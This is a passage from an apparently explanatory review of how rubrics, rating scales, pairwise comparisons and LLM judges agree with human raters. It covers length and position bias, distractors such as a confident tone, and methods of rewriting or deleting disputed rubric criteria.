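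| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave better documents more points for what they contained, but the deductions cancelled the gain. The better documents were also longer, so they probably had more places to find fault. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores ranked the excellent document above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Across all three pairs of levels, the average rose from 37% to 71%, so its scores did as well as its pooled comparisons on this measure.

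Removing the deductions hardly helped the lawyers. Their figure for excellent against intermediate documents rose from 57% to 63%, and their figure for excellent against good ones stayed at 53%. Most documents still tied on the remaining criteria, and the few differences favoured the better document only slightly.

### How much of the result is length

The document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, so the lawyers may have been rewarding length. But they didn't always pick the longer document, or they would have been right 99.3% of the time. They also didn't pick the better document more reliably when the difference in length was larger.

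To test this, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. The excellent document stayed the same, while Claude rewrote the weaker one at its original quality setting, making it longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The excellent document's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

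The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remaining part, Q:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the advantage above chance. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that the reversal changed only the direction of the length difference. But a weaker document with twice as many words may contain more useful analysis, in which case L partly reflects quality. The rewriting could also have made the document worse, for example by padding it, so that the calculation would understate the effect of length.

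Taken at face value, the split implies that the lawyers would pick the excellent document 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 300 pairs all included an excellent document and nobody ran the same test on the rubric scores, which may also benefit from length. But a large part of the 12.7-point lead could disappear if the documents were equally long.

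The lawyers' speed may have made them more likely to favour long documents. Benton and Gallacher's examiners took about a minute for every 300 words, and at that rate a lawyer would read 576 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the lawyers' comparisons, the difference in length alone was about 595 words or more. Lawyers had often seen one or both documents in an earlier pair, but many lawyers must still have skimmed. In Benton and Gallacher's study, where examiners had time to read both essays, comparisons favoured long essays no more than marking did.

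### Whether the intended order is the right one

The study measures how well lawyers' judgments match a quality ranking that a prompt created. GPT-5.4 preferred documents labeled excellent to those labeled good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. A partner at a law firm found the differences plausible, but nobody established that the documents labeled excellent were better legal work.

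Lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the intended winner in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%, which gives some reason for doubt. The more experienced group had just seven members, so the gap may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers care less about whatever the prompt changed, including length.

The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real draft might be thorough but unclear. The researchers therefore generated documents that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and had GPT-5.4, rather than lawyers, judge 1,500 pairs of them. Comparisons were right 58% of the time and rubrics 45%, about the same gap as before.

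### From evaluation to training

JudgmentBench is good evidence that adding up the points on an expert's rubric can rank documents poorly, even when lawyers do the scoring. Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons as the default for legal benchmarks, and rubrics where someone needs to know what is wrong with a document. That advice is reasonable if the documents are similar in length. Otherwise, a benchmark built on quick comparisons may mostly reward models for writing more.

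The two methods can also be combined, as in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models. Legal annotators wrote rubrics, and a language model used them to score responses to questions without a checkable answer. The developers paired responses whose scores clearly differed. An annotator then checked each pair against the rubric, and the developers kept only pairs where the annotator agreed with the scores. This makes the reason for each preference easy to inspect. But if JudgmentBench is right that rubrics miss part of what lawyers value, the annotators' check will miss it too, because it uses the same rubric.

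Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of label, so their results don't show which would produce a better legal assistant. Pooling judgements favoured comparisons in the rank correlations, and it should do the same in a reward model, which also pools many judgements. But if the lawyers share a bias towards length, the reward model will probably learn it too. Rubrics have improved models in medicine and research planning, where the criteria often came from a reference answer or a published paper. The criteria for good legal drafting may be harder to list. Finding out which kind of label works better would require training one model on each and having lawyers compare their outputs at equal length.

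## How rating scales and rubrics change agreement between judges

JudgmentBench tested one company's rubrics, and the lawyers might have done better with different ones. The writer of a judge's instructions must choose how many points the scale has, whether to include worked examples, whether to ask about all the criteria at once, and how to combine the answers. Each choice can change how much judges agree, but a change that increases agreement among LLM judges doesn't always increase their agreement with people.

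### How many points the scale has

For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed a scale for judging chatbots that misuse what they remember about a user, such as by letting memories of someone's schooling affect the answer to a medical question. They had three LLM judges score 30 samples on each scale from five points to ten.

| Points on the scale | All three judges gave the same score | Same result after grouping scores into bands | Spread of scores, relative to the scale |
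|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 55.2% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 46.7% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 43.3% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 63.3% | 0.088 |

The five-point scale did best on all these measures, so they adopted it. Some of the sharp fall in exact matches is to be expected, because a finer scale gives judges more ways to differ. Three judges who picked scores at random would all match 4% of the time on five points and 1% of the time on ten. Grouping the scores into bands removes most of the gap between those two scales, leaving 21 matches out of 30 on five points and 19 on ten. The test used no human labels, so it can't show which scale gives the most accurate scores.

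A shorter scale can have more exact matches even when a better statistic, such as weighted kappa, shows lower agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues found that their chosen judge matched the median human score on 56% of samples with a five-point scale and 80% with a three-point scale, but weighted kappa was 0.69 for the five-point scale and 0.62 for the three-point one. The two scales measured different things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale length.

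*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares grading scales using human scores. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The paper measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one judge is consistently more generous than another. If people give three responses 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

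Overall, the average LLM score agreed best with the average human score on the 0–5 scale, less well on the 0–100 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, though the best range varied between benchmarks. The length of the scale alone can't explain this order. Judges could also use fractions on every scale, so 3.5 out of 5 was as precise as 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore shows that the range of numbers affects how people and models score, but not that fewer steps are better.

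If a judge formed an opinion and then converted it to the requested scale, its scores on the three scales would match after rescaling. They nearly did on tasks such as rating the similarity of two sentences, but they matched much less well on chat responses and news summaries, especially when the judge was a weaker model. An 8 out of 10 in one study may therefore not mean the same as a 4 out of 5 in another, even from the same judge.

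A five-point scale is a sensible default, but neither study strongly supports it. Coarse scales also give equal scores to responses that people can tell apart, as HelpSteer2-Preference showed for helpfulness.

### One call for all the criteria or one for each

A developer can send an LLM judge all the criteria in one request or each criterion in a separate request. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on texts that people had already marked.

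The first set contained 250 responses, five for each of 50 instructions. Three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each requirement. The second set contained school essays from three writing tasks. Each essay had an overall score and separate scores for four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B served as judges. The table shows Kendall's correlation between each judge and the human raters.

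| How the judge marked | Instructions, GPT-4o | Instructions, Llama | Essays, GPT-4o | Essays, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.587 | 0.647 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| One call per criterion | 0.464 | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.603 |
| One call per criterion, with examples and context | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

The essay figures are averages over the three writing tasks for overall scores and over all 13 criteria for separate marks.

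On the instructions, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate call and 0.167 when it answered them all in one call. Llama's correlation fell almost as much. The models answered "yes" more often in joint calls, and their answers were distributed more like the experts' in separate calls.

Huynh and colleagues attribute the drift to confirmation bias. A language model answers the questions in order, and each answer depends partly on the earlier ones. Marking response C as brief and polite, for example, makes a judge more likely to mark its wrong arrival time as correct. Once nearly every question gets a "yes", the marks no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

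The overall score did best, at 0.536, but it's harder to compare with the others because Huynh and colleagues checked overall scores against the experts' overall scores, and yes-or-no answers against the experts' yes-or-no answers. Labels with only two values contain many ties, which lower the maximum Kendall's correlation can reach. If the experts' answers split evenly, a judge that gave every correct "yes" a higher probability than every correct "no" would reach only 0.71. With five equally common scores, the maximum would be 0.89.

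On the essays, separate calls made much less difference, and almost none for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, separate calls agreed significantly better with people on six of the 13 criteria, and joint calls did on four. With Llama, separate calls agreed significantly better on eleven criteria and joint calls on none.

In two of the writing tasks, when judges scored all the criteria in one call, agreement dropped on the third criterion, language use, and recovered on the fourth. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the order of the criteria may bias the judge, or that judges struggle with language use. The second explanation seems more likely, because agreement also dropped on language use when judges scored each criterion in a separate call, where the criteria have no order.

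Both judges date from 2024, and current models may drift less, so developers should repeat the test with the judge they plan to use instead of relying on the 0.167 figure.

Joint calls may still be good enough for ranking models. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to assess 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. For each conversation, the judges answered about 13 yes-or-no questions in a single call. Even the two judges that differed most gave 14 of the 16 models the same rank. When the judges instead gave each response one score from 1 to 10, only 7 ranks matched. If a judge drifts towards "yes" by the same amount for every model, the drift doesn't change the models' order.

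The researchers then removed about a third of the questions, including those that every model passed, and all 16 ranks matched. But one filter chose questions to remove using the ranking of the same 16 models, so the perfect match is less impressive than it looks. Removing the easy questions also lowered the share of unanimous verdicts from 87.6% to 83.8%. The study didn't compare either ranking with human judgements, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that they were right.

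### Worked examples and reference answers

In the last row of their results, Huynh and colleagues added background information and three marked examples, one good, one average and one poor. On the essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria, by an average of 0.05 compared with separate calls alone. Examples can show how strict the human raters were, which written descriptions of each level often don't.

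Llama's agreement did not improve on average, and it fell significantly on three criteria in the first writing task. Neither judge improved much on the yes-or-no questions about instructions. The example essays shared a writing task and rubric with the essay under review, but each instruction had its own questions, so the examples covered different questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

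The original rubrics for overall essay scores came with 10 to 18 example essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two writing tasks, from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. In the first two tasks, the examples included explanations of the scores, so the drops may have come more from losing the explanations than from having fewer essays.

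A reference answer helps judges by showing what a good response to a particular prompt contains. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 LLM judges an answer written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them, and had them compare two other responses to the same prompt. Across five sets of human preferences, the judges picked the response humans preferred 79.1% of the time with a reference and 73.7% without one. Pairs of judges agreed with each other 81.4% of the time with a reference, up from 76.6% without one.

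The judges needed instructions for using the reference. Adding one to a standard prompt with little guidance raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%. The better prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and penalise material that went beyond it. Weaker judges gained most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already at 85.6%, gained only 0.3 points.

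Agreement and accuracy both rose here, and the rise in accuracy can explain the rise in agreement. If two independent judges each went from 73.7% to 79.1% accuracy, their agreement rate would rise by about 6 percentage points because they would both be right more often.

The references also helped in training. Shi and colleagues had two small models judge their own responses, then trained each model with DPO on its best and worst ones. When the models judged with references from DeepSeek-V3, they ended up scoring about 5 points higher on AlpacaEval and 2 to 5 points higher on Arena-Hard than when they judged without references. However, a judge may mark down a good response for taking a different approach from the reference. This matters more for a story than for a calculation, and one of the two models gained less on creative tasks than on coding and maths.

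### The rule that combines the marks

Developers have to combine separate marks before they can compare them with an overall judgement. Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance for the essays and the share of questions answered "yes" for the instructions.

Under Pareto dominance, a lower mark on any one criterion prevents a win, so a single mistake can change the result. Suppose one essay is better than another on all five criteria, and a judge has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. The judge will get all five right only 77% of the time, and in nearly all other cases neither essay will dominate. Adding up the marks would usually still favour the better essay.

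An occasional error has little effect on the share of "yes" answers, but this measure treats every requirement as equally important. The three experts' overall scores for the instruction responses correlated with their own shares of "yes" answers at only about 0.54. A judge that matched all their "yes" and "no" answers would therefore still fail to reproduce their overall scores if it scored responses by the share of "yes" answers.

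Huynh and colleagues conclude that cautious combining rules tend to lower agreement. That is plausible, but they used one rule for essays and another for instructions, so their results can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the task. They also suggest that the results on the instructions were poor because the share of "yes" answers ignores differences in importance between questions. But the judge and the experts answered the same questions in that comparison, so unequal importance should affect both alike.

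On the essays, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with its own combined criterion marks at 0.75 to 0.82 when it marked all criteria in one call. The correlations between people's overall scores and combined marks were lower, at 0.59 to 0.68, partly because different people gave the two kinds of score. The same GPT-4o overall scores correlated with human scores at only 0.44 to 0.70, so a judge can be consistent across formats without agreeing as closely with people.

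### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

LLM judges can also agree with one another for reasons that people don't share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,182 responses about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored every response on three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

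| Criterion | Two LLM judges | Two people | An LLM judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

The researchers call task quality objective because raters can verify the requirements it covers, and they call linguistic acceptability and hallucinations subjective. On task quality, the correlation between a judge and a person was 88% of the correlation between two people. It was 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, even though the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. But hallucinations are false statements, so the difference may be how easily raters can check a criterion. The study had only one objective criterion, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

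The geometry in the title represents correlation. Each rater's scores are treated as an arrow with one coordinate per response. Once the scores are centred, the cosine of the angle between two raters' arrows equals the correlation between their scores. The angle is 0° if their scores rise and fall together and 90° if their scores are unrelated.

Averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual noise, which makes the average easier to match than any single person. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with the 0.474 correlation between two people is unfair because the judges had an easier target. For a fair comparison, the researchers set one person aside and measured both that person and the judges against the average of the other two.

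| Criterion | Angle for a person | Angle for an LLM judge | Projected angle for unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 56.4° | 60.7° | 50.0° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 64.4° | 75.4° | 66.5° |
| Hallucinations | 63.8° | 73.1° | 64.6° |

Averaging LLM judges removes their individual errors but not their shared ones. On task quality, two LLM judges together did better than one person. On the other two criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the researchers project that no number of similar judges would match one person, although a very large panel would come within about 2° and 1° respectively. This projection extrapolates from only five judges.

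Models can use more of a rating scale without agreeing much more with people. On a separate set of medical questions, three open models spread their scores only about a third as widely as people did. After training on human labels, they spread their scores slightly more widely than people, but the average angle between their scores and the human scores only fell from 87.7° to 87.1°. Agreement with people was also low when judges compared answers instead of scoring them. On 2,430 pairs of medical answers, kappa was 0.445 between LLM judges and 0.128 between LLM judges and people.

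The gap between the two kinds of agreement varied widely by language. It was largest in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu, so developers can't assume that a result in one language will hold in another.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and a developer might try rewording it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to do this without human labels. They divided each rubric into clauses and had five judges from three companies mark a small set of responses on every clause. For each clause, they counted how often pairs of judges disagreed. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the responses that had split the judges, along with the judges' reasons, and had it rewrite the most disputed clauses. It rewrote at most half the clauses in each rubric, and never more than five. The new clauses included examples of clear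 passes and clear failures where the small set contained them.

Agreement could rise after these edits even if the method had picked the wrong clauses, because Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context can raise agreement by themselves. Han and Kim therefore made a control version of each rubric. The same model rewrote an equal number of clauses, picked at random from those the method had not selected, regardless of how much the judges disagreed on them. It followed the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. If the method's version raises agreement more than the control does, the choice of clauses must have mattered.

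The table shows the main results for SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had scored.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, as a list of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |

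Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original rubric, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the random control, so disagreement did identify the clauses that judges read differently. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it reached 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Two other datasets didn't meet this standard. Alpha fell by 0.012 on HealthBench and rose by 0.027 on USR, a set of conversations about general topics. Agreement with people didn't change significantly on either dataset. HealthBench was a weak test because the edits changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items.

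On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but together they give no reason to think that targeting disputed clauses has an undetected benefit.

Judges probably disagree about a clause because it has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose a rubric for the train question says only that the answer should be "brief". Response A gives the time and then wishes the user a good journey. Some judges pass it because it has two short sentences, and others fail it because the user didn't ask for the good wishes. If the editor changes the clause to "takes no more than two sentences", every judge will pass A. That verdict is wrong if the human annotators treated the good wishes as padding.

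A criterion that is awkward to apply can also lead judges to the same wrong verdict, which an agreement statistic would still count as agreement. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges marked it as met for a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One judge correctly explained that the response should fail but recorded the criterion as met, and the other gave only a score.

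Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so the judges may have interpreted the new wording with unusual consistency. The gain in alpha could be smaller with a more varied panel.

### Deleting disputed criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, also looked for criteria on which LLM judges disagree, but deleted them. They gave each criterion a score:

measurability = (1 + responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + all responses)

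They kept the criterion if its score was at least 0.80. With 15 responses, the judges had to be unanimous on at least 13, which gives a score of 0.82. Unanimity on 12 gives 0.76.

A rule stricter than the 0.80 threshold would discard too many good criteria. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 5% of verdicts. On a clear yes-or-no criterion, all three will agree on a given response 86% of the time, but they will agree on 15 responses in a row only 10% of the time. Requiring unanimity on all 15 would therefore delete nine out of ten clear criteria. The 0.80 threshold would keep about 64% of clear criteria.

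Deleting criteria below the threshold raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on the legal documents from JudgmentBench. With a looser threshold of 0.50, kappa was 0.661.

This is compatible with Han and Kim's result because deleting a criterion and rewriting it have different effects. Suppose LLM judges match people on 95% of verdicts for six criteria and on 60% for the other four, which makes 81% overall. Deleting those four raises the figure to 95% without changing any verdicts. The 0.743 likewise reflects an easier set of criteria rather than better judges. Rewriting the four keeps all ten criteria and changes some of the verdicts, so agreement rises only if the new wording brings the judges closer to the annotators' reading.

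Deleting disputed criteria narrows what a rubric covers. On two sets of criteria for financial reports, the same threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria and 81 of 195. In the audit described earlier, most of GPT-4o's disagreements with people were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. If the disputed criteria here concern the same qualities, deleting them leaves a rubric that measures mainly what is easy to check. Higher agreement on each remaining criterion also doesn't guarantee that the total score will rank documents well. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments on JudgmentBench, rubric scores rose with the intended quality level on average but ordered the documents within a task poorly.

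Disagreement among the judges also only weakly predicted which legal criteria they got wrong. A criterion's measurability correlated at only 0.127 with how well the judges matched the human labels on it. On the financial reports, where LLM verdicts served as the standard, the correlations were 0.589 and 0.558. Shared errors may explain the difference, because if all the judges wrongly answer "yes" to the same criterion, they agree perfectly and the filter keeps that criterion. The LLM judges answered "yes" in 56% to 63% of their legal verdicts, while 47% of the human labels were "yes".

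Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then consulting a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what each clause should mean. This takes some human effort, but it keeps the criterion in the rubric and gives the editor a reason to choose one reading over another.

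## Which label formats are easiest to mislead

Even when judges agree on what a criterion means, features irrelevant to it can still sway them. Researchers call these features distractors. For example, a judge asked which of two answers is more accurate may pick the one that sounds more confident. Some label formats give distractors more influence than others.

### Why a forced choice magnifies small differences

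Suppose a judge must pick the more accurate of two answers to the train question. Both give 16:25, but one has a more confident tone. Since they are equally accurate, a judge who picks a winner must be using something other than accuracy. If the tone makes one answer seem even slightly better, a consistent judge will pick it every time.

Rounding scores can hide the effect of a misleading feature such as a confident tone. Suppose the tone adds 0.2 points to a judge's rating on a scale from 1 to 7. If the judge rounds to whole numbers, two otherwise equal answers will get different scores only about 20% of the time, when a rounding boundary falls between them. But rounding hides a real 0.2-point difference in quality just as often, so a format may be hard to mislead only because it is insensitive to small differences.

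### Adding distractors to finished responses

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three distractors: a confident tone, wordiness and flattery. Four open-weight models acted as judges, each scoring single responses from 1 to 7 and comparing pairs in both orders, with a tie option.

One test used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked that the responses followed the instructions, and GPT-4 added the distractors. The judges were told to assess only the formatting and ignore length, so the right verdict was always a tie.

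The other test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing and maths, with responses from six older models. The researchers recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the other one, and counted how often the preference flipped.

| Judge | Ties, comparisons | Ties, scores | Flips, comparisons | Flips, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
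| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, preferences flipped in 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with scores. The large judges did no better than the small ones, and the three distractors had almost the same effect. The judges hardly ever used the tie option, although every pair in the formatting test should have been a tie.

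Some of the flips may come from better writing rather than distraction. o3-mini is a much stronger writer than some of the models whose responses it edited, such as Alpaca-13B, so it may have improved the text in general. The researchers didn't have it rewrite responses without adding a distractor, which would have shown how many flips come from better writing.

The low flip rate for scores is also hard to interpret, because a judge that gave every response a 6 would always tie and never flip. A third experiment helps show whether scores still detect real differences. The judges saw one response that followed all three formatting instructions and another that broke one, two or three of them. They usually identified the better response with both comparisons and scores. When the researchers made the worse response sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that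 response broke only one or two instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate as before.

The scores weren't blind in this test. But a judge can count paragraphs without seeing a second response, while many other qualities are harder to assess without one.

### What scores miss

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on 319 misleading pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. In each misleading pair, one response followed the instruction and the other looked better but didn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

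| Judge | Misleading, scores | Misleading, comparisons | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Judges did better on every misleading test and worse on every ordinary one when they gave scores. The advantage on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o did 17 points worse with scoring. Part of that loss probably comes from ties, because the researchers used the judges' plain scores on ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which makes ties rare.

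Judges often noticed the worse response's faults and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong choice, and 64 correctly described the worse response's weaknesses. To fix this, they had the judge analyse each response separately and then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of pair. The method needs an extra call for each response, though a developer can reuse the analysis in later comparisons.

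### Evidence from newer judges

The closest thing to a replication on 2026 judges is *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models that judge speech recordings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers raised a clip's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else, all five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 58%. One of the five gave both clips the same score but still preferred the louder one when comparing them.

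People also preferred the louder clip, 61% of the time, but they differed from the judges on wording. When two clips had the same meaning but one used richer language, the judges preferred the richer clip 71% of the time and people 55%. Padding the shorter clip with silence didn't help it, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. Scores showed no consistent preference for richer language, though another distractor, an emotional delivery, changed the scores of four out of five judges.

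The extra sensitivity of comparisons also has benefits. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of the difference between AI systems would remain if the judge changed, given unlimited prompts. On a scale where 1 means all of it, comparisons reached 0.99, while 0-to-5 scores reached 0.60 to 0.79. With only current judges on the panel, the range for scores rose to 0.80 to 0.93. The figure for comparisons is based on only 11 systems, but it is consistent with the results on ordinary pairs.

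However, Anand's measure counts a distractor that sways every judge as a real difference. Comparisons seem to pick up small differences of all kinds, so they are most useful when the responses differ mainly in the quality the developer cares about.

### Position and length

A judge comparing two responses may also favour one because of its position, a weakness that separate scores avoid. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 LLM judges the same pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. The first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias, and two of the most biased judges were also among the most consistent.

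In Anand's experiment, systems' win rates were 8.6 points higher when their responses came first, and one system gained 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was only 7.0 points, so an uncontrolled order alone could produce an improvement of typical size. About 16% of the papers that Anand audited controlled the order.

Running each comparison in both orders largely cancels position bias. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge favours the first slot by 1. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording a tie, or asking a person, when the verdict changes with the order. Recording ties this way also adds a label that judges rarely declare themselves.

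Swapping the order of the responses doesn't stop a confident tone from misleading a judge, because the tone stays with the response. Tripathi and colleagues' judges saw every pair in both orders and still reversed their preferences a third of the time.

Length is harder to correct for because a longer response may be better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. This suggests that LLM judges no longer have much length bias, but the researchers didn't vary length while keeping the content fixed, and a correlation so close to zero is surprising if better answers tend to be longer. Among human judges, length may explain most of the lawyers' preference for the better documents in JudgmentBench.

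Developers can tell the judge to penalise padding, or they can shorten the longer response before judging, though this may remove something useful. *OSCAR* (2026) instead extends the Bradley-Terry model with terms for position, length and whether the judge and the response come from the same model family. This separates the judge's biases from the estimated quality of the responses. However, if longer responses are better, the length term will remove some of their deserved advantage.

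### When other responses change the verdict

LLM judges can break the Plackett-Luce assumption that a preference between two responses doesn't depend on the other responses in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When C or D came first in the list, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

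Some of these reversals may follow a pattern that psychologists have found in human choices. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 paper, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured a job candidate more when the list also included a slightly worse version of that candidate. On the train question, adding an even longer copy of B (correct but long) could help B against D (correct but rude), because B would seem short by comparison.

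Newer models' choices still depend on which other options are offered. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a model sorted customers' messages into categories. Adding one unrelated or similar category changed its top choice on 5–6% of messages, and on 14–16% of the difficult ones. Accuracy barely changed, so an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the effect.

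A judge that scores responses is easier to mislead when it sees several at once. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared ratings of the same answer with and without other answers in view. Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the others were correct, while GPT-5.4-mini rated it lower, so no single correction would work for both judges.

The order of responses also affects listwise rankings. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked responses by how funny they were and placed the response listed first at the bottom of its ranking in 67% of cases. A Llama model did so in 39%. Developers can average rankings over several random orders, but balancing the positions isn't enough. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that a recommender can favour no position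 on average and still change its preferences when the order changes.

### Inflated and compressed scores

Judges that score responses separately may be too generous. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges scored most solutions to research-level maths problems close to 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's open models used much more of the scale.

How leniently LLMs mark depends on the judge and the task. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges marked 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama-3.3-70B was the only lenient judge, giving 30 points more than people on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer. The judges also compressed the scale, giving the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 fewer. Errors in the human marks could explain some of this, because essays that people happened to mark too high are more likely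 to end up in the top fifth. On a different task, with a rubric that mostly listed faults, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges were more lenient than experts.

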